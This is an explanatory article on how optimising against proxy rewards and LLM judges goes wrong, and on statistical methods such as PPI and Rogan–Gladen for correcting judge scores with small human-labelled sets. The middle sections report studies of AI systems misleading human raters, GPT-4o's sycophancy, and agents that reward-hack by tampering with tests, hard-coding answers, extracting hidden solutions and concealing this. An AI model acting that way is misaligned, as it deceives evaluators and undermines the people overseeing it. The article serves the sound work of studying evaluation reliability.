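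To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the distribution of answers has moved away from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

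reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first and β how strongly it bends back down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score reaches its maximum of 1 when the developer picks the best of about 150 answers. If β is 0.2, the maximum is 1.25, at about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

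Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could optimise further against them before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter model because it started with a higher gold score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

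Developers often add a penalty to keep a model close to its original version. In this experiment, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

The main limitation is that the gold labels came from a model. The experiment measures how a proxy departs from those labels, but not whether the labels differ from what people want. The reward models also shared an architecture and probably made correlated errors, so a proxy might fail sooner when judged by real people.

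#### Later experiments

Some newer methods train a language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve found for reinforcement learning fits these methods too. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. The gold standard was again a model, GPT-4, which judged the answers.

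In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the best achievable score depends on the amount of preference data, a relationship that Gao and colleagues could not describe with a simple formula. In this theory, the possible gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of log M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. Once the divergence exceeds log M, further optimisation cannot help and may do harm.

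They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M fitted the peak scores well, even when random noise made a third of the labels wrong. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well. Under either fit, extra data brings diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40%.

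### Training that misleads raters

If the gold labels come from people, optimisation can also make those labels less accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. The study used programming problems and multiple-choice questions about long passages, because both have known answers. Raters had ten minutes to judge a program and three minutes to judge an answer about a passage, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

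For the passages, the researchers trained models against one of two reward models, one trained on human judgements on the same kind of task and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded models for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how raters checked programs.

| Reward used in training | Change in raters' approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
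|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers were hardly more accurate. In the first case, the raters' specificity fell from 59% to 35%, so an evaluator who used the figure from before training to correct the later scores would have overestimated the trained model's accuracy. The trained models invented more persuasive evidence about the passages. They also wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read and passed all of the raters' own tests.

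Later work casts doubt on how far this result applies to normal training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that it had cut most of the passages short. About 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passages, so they could reward an argument only for how plausible it sounded.

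Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena case with full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had fallen slightly when they repeated the original set-up. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human raters or retrain the programming model, although the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

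The original result is therefore weak evidence about well-run RLHF, but better evidence about what happens when a grader cannot check an answer, since a correct answer then earns the model no extra reward. Companies may still face this problem on tasks too long or difficult for raters to check.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

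OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that may have contributed to ChatGPT's sycophancy, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

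The update had done well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy that might have confirmed this. It released the update because of the positive user results, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured some of the same things as the new reward. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, users' preferences between answers, and usage. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings should do better on such a test whether it has become more helpful or more flattering. The model had not been trained in the same way to satisfy the expert testers, so their judgement was more independent evidence, even though it was vague and came from a few people. OpenAI has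 since said it will add tests for sycophancy and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

### Choosing the best of many leaderboard entries

Developers can also optimise against a proxy without training on it, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let companies do this, and that Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

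To measure the effect, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. They also simulated the gain from testing more versions, but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

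Arena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so their scores differed by no more than chance would produce. It also argued that the simulation depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the scores vary. In its own simulation, testing 50 identical versions raised the best score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

The overlap does not address the main complaint, because a company that publishes only its best score exploits chance differences. If each score has a margin of error of about ±20 points, roughly that of the identical copies, the top scorer among 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points too high on average. Arena is right that this bias shrinks as new votes arrive. If a version's score was 20 points too high after 3,000 votes, 9,000 more would cut the error to about 5 points. Arena said that if more than 10 versions had been tested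 in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, distinguishes this luck from real differences between versions. It argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best model. But the version that wins the most votes may not be the most useful, because voters also reward style, and collecting more votes will not remove that error.

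Training on leaderboard data raises a similar problem. Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, which raised its win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9% but had limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so the result may not apply to human votes.

Hidden selection matters most when a model's lead is large enough to look real but too small to survive a correction. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant even before correcting for selection. One of the remaining leads would no longer be significant if the company had tested as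 few as three versions.

The size of the correction depends on how similar the private versions are. Nearly identical versions tend to get the same questions right, so testing more of them adds few chances for a lucky score. In the scenarios Yang and Chen considered, 27 related versions required the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Outsiders cannot work out the exact correction, because companies do not publish the number of versions or their scores.

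### AI agents that cheat on tests

In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to game the proxy deliberately, because the models were not capable enough. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. By 2026, AI agents often engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that hard-code the answers to tests or tamper with the tests themselves, sometimes after being told not to. It cites a finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. Reading that reasoning could help evaluators catch many cases, but it would help less with episodes that lack a rationale.

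According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. If that rate applied to an agent with a measured success rate of 50%, its success rate without cheating would be at most 42%. The true share could be higher because evaluators may miss some cases.

Cheating can leave an evaluator with no usable score. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model can complete it half of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270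 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

Neither figure measures what the model could do if it followed the rules. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success gives credit for work the model did not do. In some runs, the model exploited bugs in the test environment or extracted hidden solutions, then tried to hide what it had done.

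In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation searched for information about how the evaluation would be scored. Agents that learn this can tailor their work to the grader, so their scores may be a poor guide to how they would behave without one.

### Whether moderate optimisation usually helps

Developers have good reasons to optimise against proxies despite these failures. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score rose before it fell, and a developer who stopped near the peak would have had a better model. Chandna and colleagues got a large gain in accuracy once the reward model was given the passage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that some proxy errors do no harm. If a proxy overstates every answer's score by the same amount, it still ranks the answers correctly, so the highest-scoring answer is still the best one. The paper also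 cites theoretical work in which the true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

Accuracy seems to have fallen immediately in *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a language model on legal questions. The table shows the first three checkpoints from a run of 476 training steps, with accuracy measured on 84 questions.

| Training step | Proxy reward | True accuracy |
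|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points. The answers were longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Stopping after a tenth of the training would not have avoided the harm. The KL divergence was still below 0.01 at step 45, so limiting how far the model could move might not have helped either.

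This failure could reasonably be blamed on a bad proxy rather than on moderate optimisation, since the correlation between the proxy and true rewards stayed near zero during training. But the researchers knew the correlation only because they had the correct answers. The three-answer example shows that a proxy can also look good on ordinary outputs and still fail under fairly light selection.

A developer cannot tell from the proxy score when to stop optimising, because the score keeps rising after the true value has peaked. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes Wahi's attempt to improve a prompt automatically. A score for "rationale alignment" rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the model copied the expected wording, but its precision in identifying defects did not improve.

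Moderate optimisation against a proxy often helps, but a developer needs gold labels to tell how much is too much. The developer should label the optimised system's own outputs at several points during training, because labels collected beforehand may not cover any of the outputs that optimisation makes common.

Developers can also use fresh labels to retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final gold score by β × d × log k, assuming α and β stay the same in every round. Going from one round to two would then add as much as going from four to eight. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly concludes that repeated retraining slows the decline but brings diminishing gains.

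## Correcting a proxy score with a small gold set

An evaluator can use a few hundred gold labels to correct a score based on thousands of proxy labels. Usually, the evaluator starts with a large pool of items that all have proxy labels, draws a random sample from it, obtains gold labels for the sample, and measures how far off the proxy is on those items. Survey researchers call this design two-phase sampling and use it to combine a cheap measurement of many people with an expensive one of a few.

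Suppose a developer wants to know how many of a chatbot's 10,000 outputs are correct. An LLM judge passes 72% of them. Human experts then check a random sample of 400, with these results.

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 216 | 24 | 240 |
| Incorrect | 64 | 96 | 160 |
| Total | 280 | 120 | 400 |

The human labels alone give an accuracy of 240/400, or 60%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or 0.024. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from 55% to 65%. The judge's score has a standard error of only 0.004 because it covers 10,000 outputs, but it is biased. On the outputs that both graded, the judge passed 70% and the humans passed 60%. The developer wants an estimate that is as unbiased as the human score but has less chance error.

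### Three corrections

One correction comes from epidemiology. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which shows that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Their method takes the equation for the measured pass rate, p = (1 − q0) + J·θ, and solves it for the true accuracy θ:

Rogan–Gladen estimate = (p + q0 − 1) / J

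In the example, the judge's sensitivity is 216/240, or 0.9, and its specificity (q0) is 96/160, or 0.6, so J is 0.5. The estimate is (0.72 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.5, or 64%.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does not need sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for scientists who have many predictions from a machine-learning model and few real measurements. For an average, it subtracts the proxy's mean error:

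PPI estimate = proxy mean in the pool − (proxy mean in the gold set − gold mean)

This gives 0.72 − (0.70 − 0.60), or 62%. PPI is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the judge's pass rate in a random sample equals, on average, its pass rate in the pool. The two cancel, which leaves the human score. The method also works for numerical scores and for statistics such as medians and regression coefficients.

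The third method, PPI++, adjusts how much the judge contributes. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply part of the PPI formula by a weight λ:

PPI++ estimate = gold mean + λ × (proxy mean in the pool − proxy mean in the gold set)

With λ at 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ at 0 the estimate doesn't use the judge's labels. Any value chosen in advance gives an unbiased estimate, because the difference in brackets averages zero over random samples. The weight that minimises chance error is the covariance between the gold and proxy labels divided by the variance of the proxy labels, here 0.12/0.21, or 0.57. Chen and colleagues show that for yes-or-no labels and a large pool, this weight is the share of passed outputs that are correct (216/280, or 77%) minus the share of rejected outputs that are correct (24/120, or 20%). The estimate is 0.60 + 0.57 × 0.02, or about 61%.

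Fiedler shows that PPI++ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate when λ is 1/J, which is 2 in this case.

| Method | λ | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humans alone | 0 | 0.60 | 0.024 |
| PPI++ | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.021 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.62 | 0.023 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2 | 0.64 | 0.038 |

All four estimates start from the humans' 60%. They differ in how they treat the two-point gap between the judge's pass rate in the pool (72%) and in the sample (70%). The judge passed 7,200 outputs in the pool, 200 more than it would have at the sample's rate. PPI counts these as 200 extra correct outputs, which adds two points. PPI++ allows for the judge's mistakes. A pool with 200 more passes and 200 fewer rejections should contain about 114 more correct outputs (57% of 200), which adds 1.1 points.

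The Rogan–Gladen method estimates accuracy from the pass rate and the judge's error rates. Each point of accuracy raises the pass rate by only half a point, so a pass rate two points higher implies accuracy four points higher. The method uses the gold set only to measure the judge's errors. It doesn't use the fact that 60% of a random sample were correct, which is direct evidence about the pool.

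The two-point gap is probably due to chance, because it is smaller than the standard error of the judge's pass rate in a sample of 400 (2.3 points). The four estimates are consistent with one another, and none of their 95% intervals includes the judge's raw score of 72%.

#### Older names for the same methods

*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that PPI's formula for an average is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. PPI++ corresponds to their generalized regression estimator. Survey researchers traditionally predicted the missing answers from structured data, such as census records, while PPI users feed raw text or images to a model. Mozer credits the newer work with extending the approach to more kinds of statistics and making it easier to use, but argues that PPI users have overlooked fifty years of advice on drawing samples and checking for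 errors.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that PPI++ is also a control variate, a technique for reducing noise in simulations. It adjusts an estimate by a quantity that averages zero but is correlated with the estimate's chance error. In the example, the gold sample contained slightly too few outputs that the judge passes, so it probably also contained slightly too few correct ones. PPI++ adjusts for this.

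### Why the standard errors differ

Most of the chance error in PPI comes from variation in the judge's mistakes. In the gold set, the judge scored 64 outputs too high, 24 too low and 312 correctly. Its errors have a variance of 0.21, slightly below the 0.24 of the human labels, so PPI is slightly more precise than using the human labels alone.

With a worse judge, PPI can be less precise than ignoring the judge. If sensitivity were 0.8 and specificity 0.4, PPI's standard error would be 0.029, compared with 0.024 for the human labels alone. PPI++ would reduce λ to 0.24 and keep the standard error at 0.024. Angelopoulos and colleagues added the weight partly for this reason, and show that in large samples the weighted method should essentially never do worse than the gold labels alone. But evaluators normally estimate λ from the same gold labels they use for the correction, and *No Free Lunch*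 (2025) points out that theory about such estimators rarely covers small samples.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels and large random samples, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method of this general kind. PPI comes next and Rogan–Gladen last, unless the judge is perfect. In their simulations with 2,000 items, of which 1% to 10% had human labels, the confidence intervals from PPI++ were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from PPI. With a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

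The order was the same on real votes from Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues took 414 to 494 votes for each of three pairs of models, used a tenth of the votes as the gold set, and had GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 judge the answers. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits for each combination.

| Method | Average width of 90% interval | How often the interval contained the true win rate |
|---|---:|---|
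| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 | About 90% |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 | Slightly over 90% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 | 100% |

A win rate must lie between 0 and 1, so an interval 0.96 wide barely narrows it down. Intervals based on the raw judge scores never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair. The gold sets had only 41 to 49 votes, but by the standard formula those votes alone would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. With judges this weak, the correction removed the bias but seems to have given no more precision than the human votes alone.

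When the judge gives scores instead of verdicts, evaluators can sometimes do better than PPI++. PPI++ assumes the human score rises by the same amount for each extra point from the judge. Suppose outputs that a judge scores 1, 2 and 3 have average human scores of 1, 2 and 9. An evaluator can estimate those averages from the gold set and use them in place of the judge's scores. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, every corrected method stayed valid as the relationship between judge and human scores became less linear, but methods that estimated the averages separately or fitted a curve gave the narrowest intervals.

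#### Confidence intervals for judge scores

Published judge scores often come without a confidence interval, or with one that reflects only the number of outputs judged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval for the Rogan–Gladen estimate that also includes uncertainty about the judge. If the judge grades N outputs, and the gold set contains m1 correct and m0 incorrect ones, the standard error is approximately

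(1/J) × √[ p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1 ]

The three terms inside the square root are the uncertainty in the pass rate, in the specificity and in the sensitivity. In the worked example, the last two make up about 95% of the total, so having the judge grade more outputs would hardly narrow the interval. To make the interval more reliable with small gold sets, Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind the sensitivity and the specificity. Their method gives an interval of 56.5% to 71.7% in the example.

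They tested the interval in 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 levels of accuracy. It contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every level, while an interval based on the raw judge score almost never did, except at a few levels where the judge's errors canceled out. On Chatbot Arena data for six models, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time.

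A valid interval can still be wider than the one from human labels alone, as in the worked example. Lee and colleagues work out when Rogan–Gladen is more precise than human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%, and higher if the model's accuracy is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark, so whether Rogan–Gladen is more precise depends on the task as well as the judge.

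### Reusing one gold set for several models

If Rogan–Gladen is the least precise method, an evaluator might wonder why anyone would use it. The reason is that it can remain correct when the gold set comes from a different population. Suppose the developer releases a new version of the chatbot with a true accuracy of 80%, and the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity as before. The judge will pass 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%, of the new outputs. With the gold set from the old version, the methods give these estimates:

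| Method | Estimated accuracy of the new version |
|---|---:|
| Humans alone | 60% |
| PPI++ | 66% |
| PPI | 70% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 80% |

The other methods require the gold set to have the same mix of correct and incorrect outputs as the pool, and here it does not. In simulations by Lee and colleagues that compared five methods, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased when the gold set's accuracy differed from the pool's. It therefore suits a developer who tests new models every month and cannot pay for new human labels each time. The developer can measure the judge's error rates once and use them for every model, which Fiedler calls shared calibration. In model-specific calibration, each model gets its own gold labels.

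Shared calibration works only if the judge has the same false-positive and false-negative rates for every model. Suppose models A and B are both 60% accurate. The judge passes 90% of A's correct outputs but only 80% of B's, and rejects 60% of each model's incorrect outputs. It therefore passes 70% of A's outputs and 64% of B's, a false gap of six points. If the evaluator uses A's error rates for both models, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 60% for A and 48% for B, which doubles the false gap to 12 points.

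Fiedler derives the general formula. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity for the new model differ from the shared values by Δq1 and Δq0, the bias in the new model's estimated accuracy is

bias = [θ × Δq1 − (1 − θ) × Δq0] / J

Here J is the shared value. For model B this is 0.6 × (−0.1) / 0.5, or −12 points. Dividing by J correctly recovers a true gap, since imperfect judges shrink gaps to J times their true size. But it also enlarges any false gap caused by unequal error rates. With a J of 0.2, a mismatch that shifts the pass rate by two points shifts the estimate by ten.

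#### The biology test

The comparison of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the MMLU-Pro biology questions shows how much error this can cause. Gemma 3 is the better model, but raw scores from two LLM judges put it well behind. Fiedler tried to correct these scores, using a random third of the 717 questions as the gold set and the rest as the test set. Under shared calibration, only Qwen had gold labels, as if it were the developer's existing model and Gemma 3 were a new one. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

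| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---:|---:|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, model-specific | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, model-specific | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

Shared calibration made a wrong result much worse. When both models share the same error rates, Rogan–Gladen divides the raw gap by J. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen, so the raw gap of −12.7 points became about −33. Dividing by J assumes that the judge shrank a real gap, but this gap existed mainly because the judge was stricter with Gemma 3's correct answers. The correction put Gemma 3's accuracy at 24% when it was 77%.

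Giving each model its own gold labels removed the false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen correction then divided by Mistral Large's J for Gemma 3, which was only 0.09. This magnified small chance errors so much that the interval ran from a 64-point deficit to a 53-point lead.

PPI++ identified the right winner but overstated its lead by about nine points. Fiedler also ran it with half as many gold labels, and three of the four intervals from the two versions excluded the true lead. This probably happened because the third of the questions in the gold set suited Gemma 3 better than the other two-thirds did. When J is close to zero, so is the best λ, and PPI++ relies almost entirely on the gold labels. For Gemma 3 under Mistral Large, λ would be below 0.1. Two different judges led to nearly the same error, which also suggests that the gold labels were responsible. The result comes from a single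 random split, so it does not show that PPI++ would be wrong on average.

Shared calibration also failed in a case where the error rates looked similar. On the mathematics questions, the models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points. Mistral Large's J was 0.40 for Gemma 3 and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shared Rogan–Gladen estimated that Gemma 3 was behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with model-specific calibration estimated that it was behind by 0.7 points, with an interval that included the true difference.

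Failing to find a difference in J therefore does not justify shared calibration. Evaluators also need gold labels for every model just to look for a difference, which removes much of the expected saving. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

Two findings give good reason to expect such differences. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes judges as overconfident in answers from their own model family, and the coding judges discussed earlier were more lenient towards strong agents than towards weak ones.

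#### Pooling the correction

PPI can have a similar problem if an evaluator combines the gold labels from two models, calculates one average error and subtracts it from both scores. This leaves the gap between the scores unchanged. Mozer shows that the remaining bias in the gap equals the difference between the judge's average errors on the two groups (here, the two models' outputs), and that collecting more gold labels does not reduce it.

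Her example is a trial of a writing course in which an LLM scores the essays. The course may teach students to write more structured essays, which the LLM may score more accurately than less structured ones. Scoring error would then account for part of the measured benefit or lack of benefit. The solution is to calculate a separate correction for each group, as survey researchers normally do. For model comparisons, this means collecting gold labels on each model's outputs.

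### What the correction assumes

PPI's guarantee of working with any judge depends on how the evaluator chooses the gold sample. Suppose the developer in the worked example asks the experts to check only outputs that the judge passed, because those are the ones users will see. The experts find that 77% are correct, so the judge seems to overestimate accuracy by 23 points, and PPI lowers the score from 72% to 49%. This is far too low because the experts never saw the correct outputs that the judge rejected. Evaluators can sample some items more often than others if they know the sampling probabilities and weight the labels accordingly.

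Part of this assumption is easy to check because the judge has graded every output. The evaluator can compare the judge's verdicts in the gold set with those in the pool, as Mozer suggests. In the example, pass rates of 70% and 72% are consistent with a random sample. If the judge had passed 90% of the gold set, the developer would need to find out how the experts chose it. However, similar pass rates do not prove the sample is representative, because the experts could have picked outputs that are unusually easy to grade.

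The judge must also stay the same. Companies often update their models without notice, so one version may grade the gold set and another the pool. The evaluator can fix this by running the new judge on the old gold set, which requires no new human labels. Changes in the system under evaluation are harder to correct for. If training makes a model's wrong answers more convincing, both PPI and Rogan–Gladen will overestimate its accuracy until somebody labels some of the new outputs.

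Another mistake is to use the same gold labels to improve the judge and to correct it. A developer could rewrite the judge's instructions until it agreed with the experts on all 400 outputs. The judge's measured error would then be zero, so PPI would subtract nothing, even though the judge might still make many mistakes on the other 9,600. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) studies this overlap between the data that trains a predictor and the data that corrects it. The simplest solution is to use separate gold labels for each purpose. Cross-PPI splits the labels into parts and rotates their roles, so that no label corrects a judge that was trained on it.

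Finally, the gold labels have to be right, because all these methods estimate the score that the experts would have given if they had checked every output. Suppose the experts accept every correct output but also a tenth of the incorrect ones. Their score of 60% then corresponds to a true accuracy of about 56%, and the corrected estimates will be about four points too high on average, however many labels the experts provide. If the judge tends to accept the same incorrect outputs, it will also look more accurate than it is. Lee and colleagues assume that human raters either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements, which is a strong assumption for work such as essays or business advice.

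### Ranking metrics and a test at Amazon

Many evaluation scores are more complicated than an average of labels. Search evaluations, for example, often use Precision@K, the share of the first K results for a query that are relevant. People label individual results, but the score is calculated for each query. Labels within a query are related, since a confusing query may produce four bad results at once. An evaluator who treated 400 labels from 100 queries as 400 independent items would probably calculate too small a standard error.

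*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) adapts PPI++ to this case by making the query the unit of correction. For each result, the judge gives a probability that it is relevant. The method scores every combination of relevant and irrelevant results among the first K, then adds up the scores, each weighted by the combination's probability. The 2^K combinations (16 when K is 4) are manageable because the method ignores the millions of products further down. It then compares these expected scores with the human scores on the gold queries and applies the usual correction.

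For Precision@K, the sum equals the average of the judge's probabilities. If the judge gives four results probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the expected score is 0.6. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) lists as a limitation that the method treats the results as independent. This assumption does not affect the expected Precision@K, which is the same whether or not the results are independent. It would matter for a score such as whether at least one of the four results is relevant.

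The researchers repeatedly drew gold sets of 30 queries from a public dataset of Amazon shopping queries. According to one table in the paper, adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements of 60,000 other queries reduced the standard error of Precision@4 from 4.45 to 3.50 percentage points. Another table gives 4.45 instead of 3.50 for what appears to be the same set-up, which would mean no improvement, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

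They then used the method on a shopping app in India, where customers often type Hindi words in Latin script. One version of an LLM query rewriter translated the queries and corrected mistakes, and a second also kept Indian terms such as "kurti" that appear in product listings. Experts spent two hours labeling 100 queries, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged 8,400 more. An A/B test later compared both versions with the original search. The first three rows of the table give Precision@4 when partly relevant products count as irrelevant. The researchers shifted these figures to hide the real values, so only the differences within a row are meaningful.

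| | Original search | Basic rewrite | Rewrite keeping Indian terms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Judge alone | 74.9% | 77.4% | 77.6% |
| Corrected estimate | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |
| Daily sales in the A/B test | – | +4.07% | +1.74% |

Divekar and Majumder report that the corrected estimates identified the best version, which the A/B test then confirmed, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. They calculated six sets of estimates, using the first one, two or four results and a strict or loose definition of relevance. The corrected estimates put the basic rewrite first in three sets and the more elaborate rewrite first in the other three, usually by a few tenths of a point. The 100 human labels alone put the basic rewrite first in all six. They also say that the more elaborate rewrite at first looked better in the offline analysis.

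The corrected estimates consistently showed that each rewrite would improve on the original search by about three to five points, and both rewrites increased sales in the A/B test. But the judge's raw scores also put both rewrites ahead of the original, so the test does not show that the correction led to a better decision. The test also measured sales rather than relevance, and customers may buy more for reasons other than more relevant results.

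## How many gold labels a proxy can save

Dorner and colleagues use the sample efficiency factor to measure how many gold labels a proxy saves. The factor is the variance of the estimate from gold labels alone, divided by the variance of the estimate that also uses the proxy. Variance, the square of the standard error, halves when the number of labels doubles, so a factor of 2 means that adding the proxy reduces the variance as much as doubling the gold labels would. In the previous section's example, where an LLM judge graded 10,000 outputs and people graded 400 of them, PPI++ had a factor of about 1.4, so its estimate was as precise as one from about 550 human labels alone.

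### The ceiling

If the pool is so large that the proxy's mean in it has no chance error, all the error in a PPI++ estimate with weight λ comes from the n items in the gold set:

variance = (variance of gold − 2λ × covariance + λ² × variance of proxy) / n

Substituting the best λ (covariance / variance of proxy) leaves (1 − ρ²) × variance of gold / n, where ρ is the correlation between gold and proxy scores. Gold labels alone give variance of gold / n, so

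highest possible factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

For a pool of N items that includes the gold set, the factor is 1 / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)].

| Correlation ρ | Pool 10 times the gold set | Pool 100 times the gold set | Unlimited pool | Most gold labels saved |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 81% |

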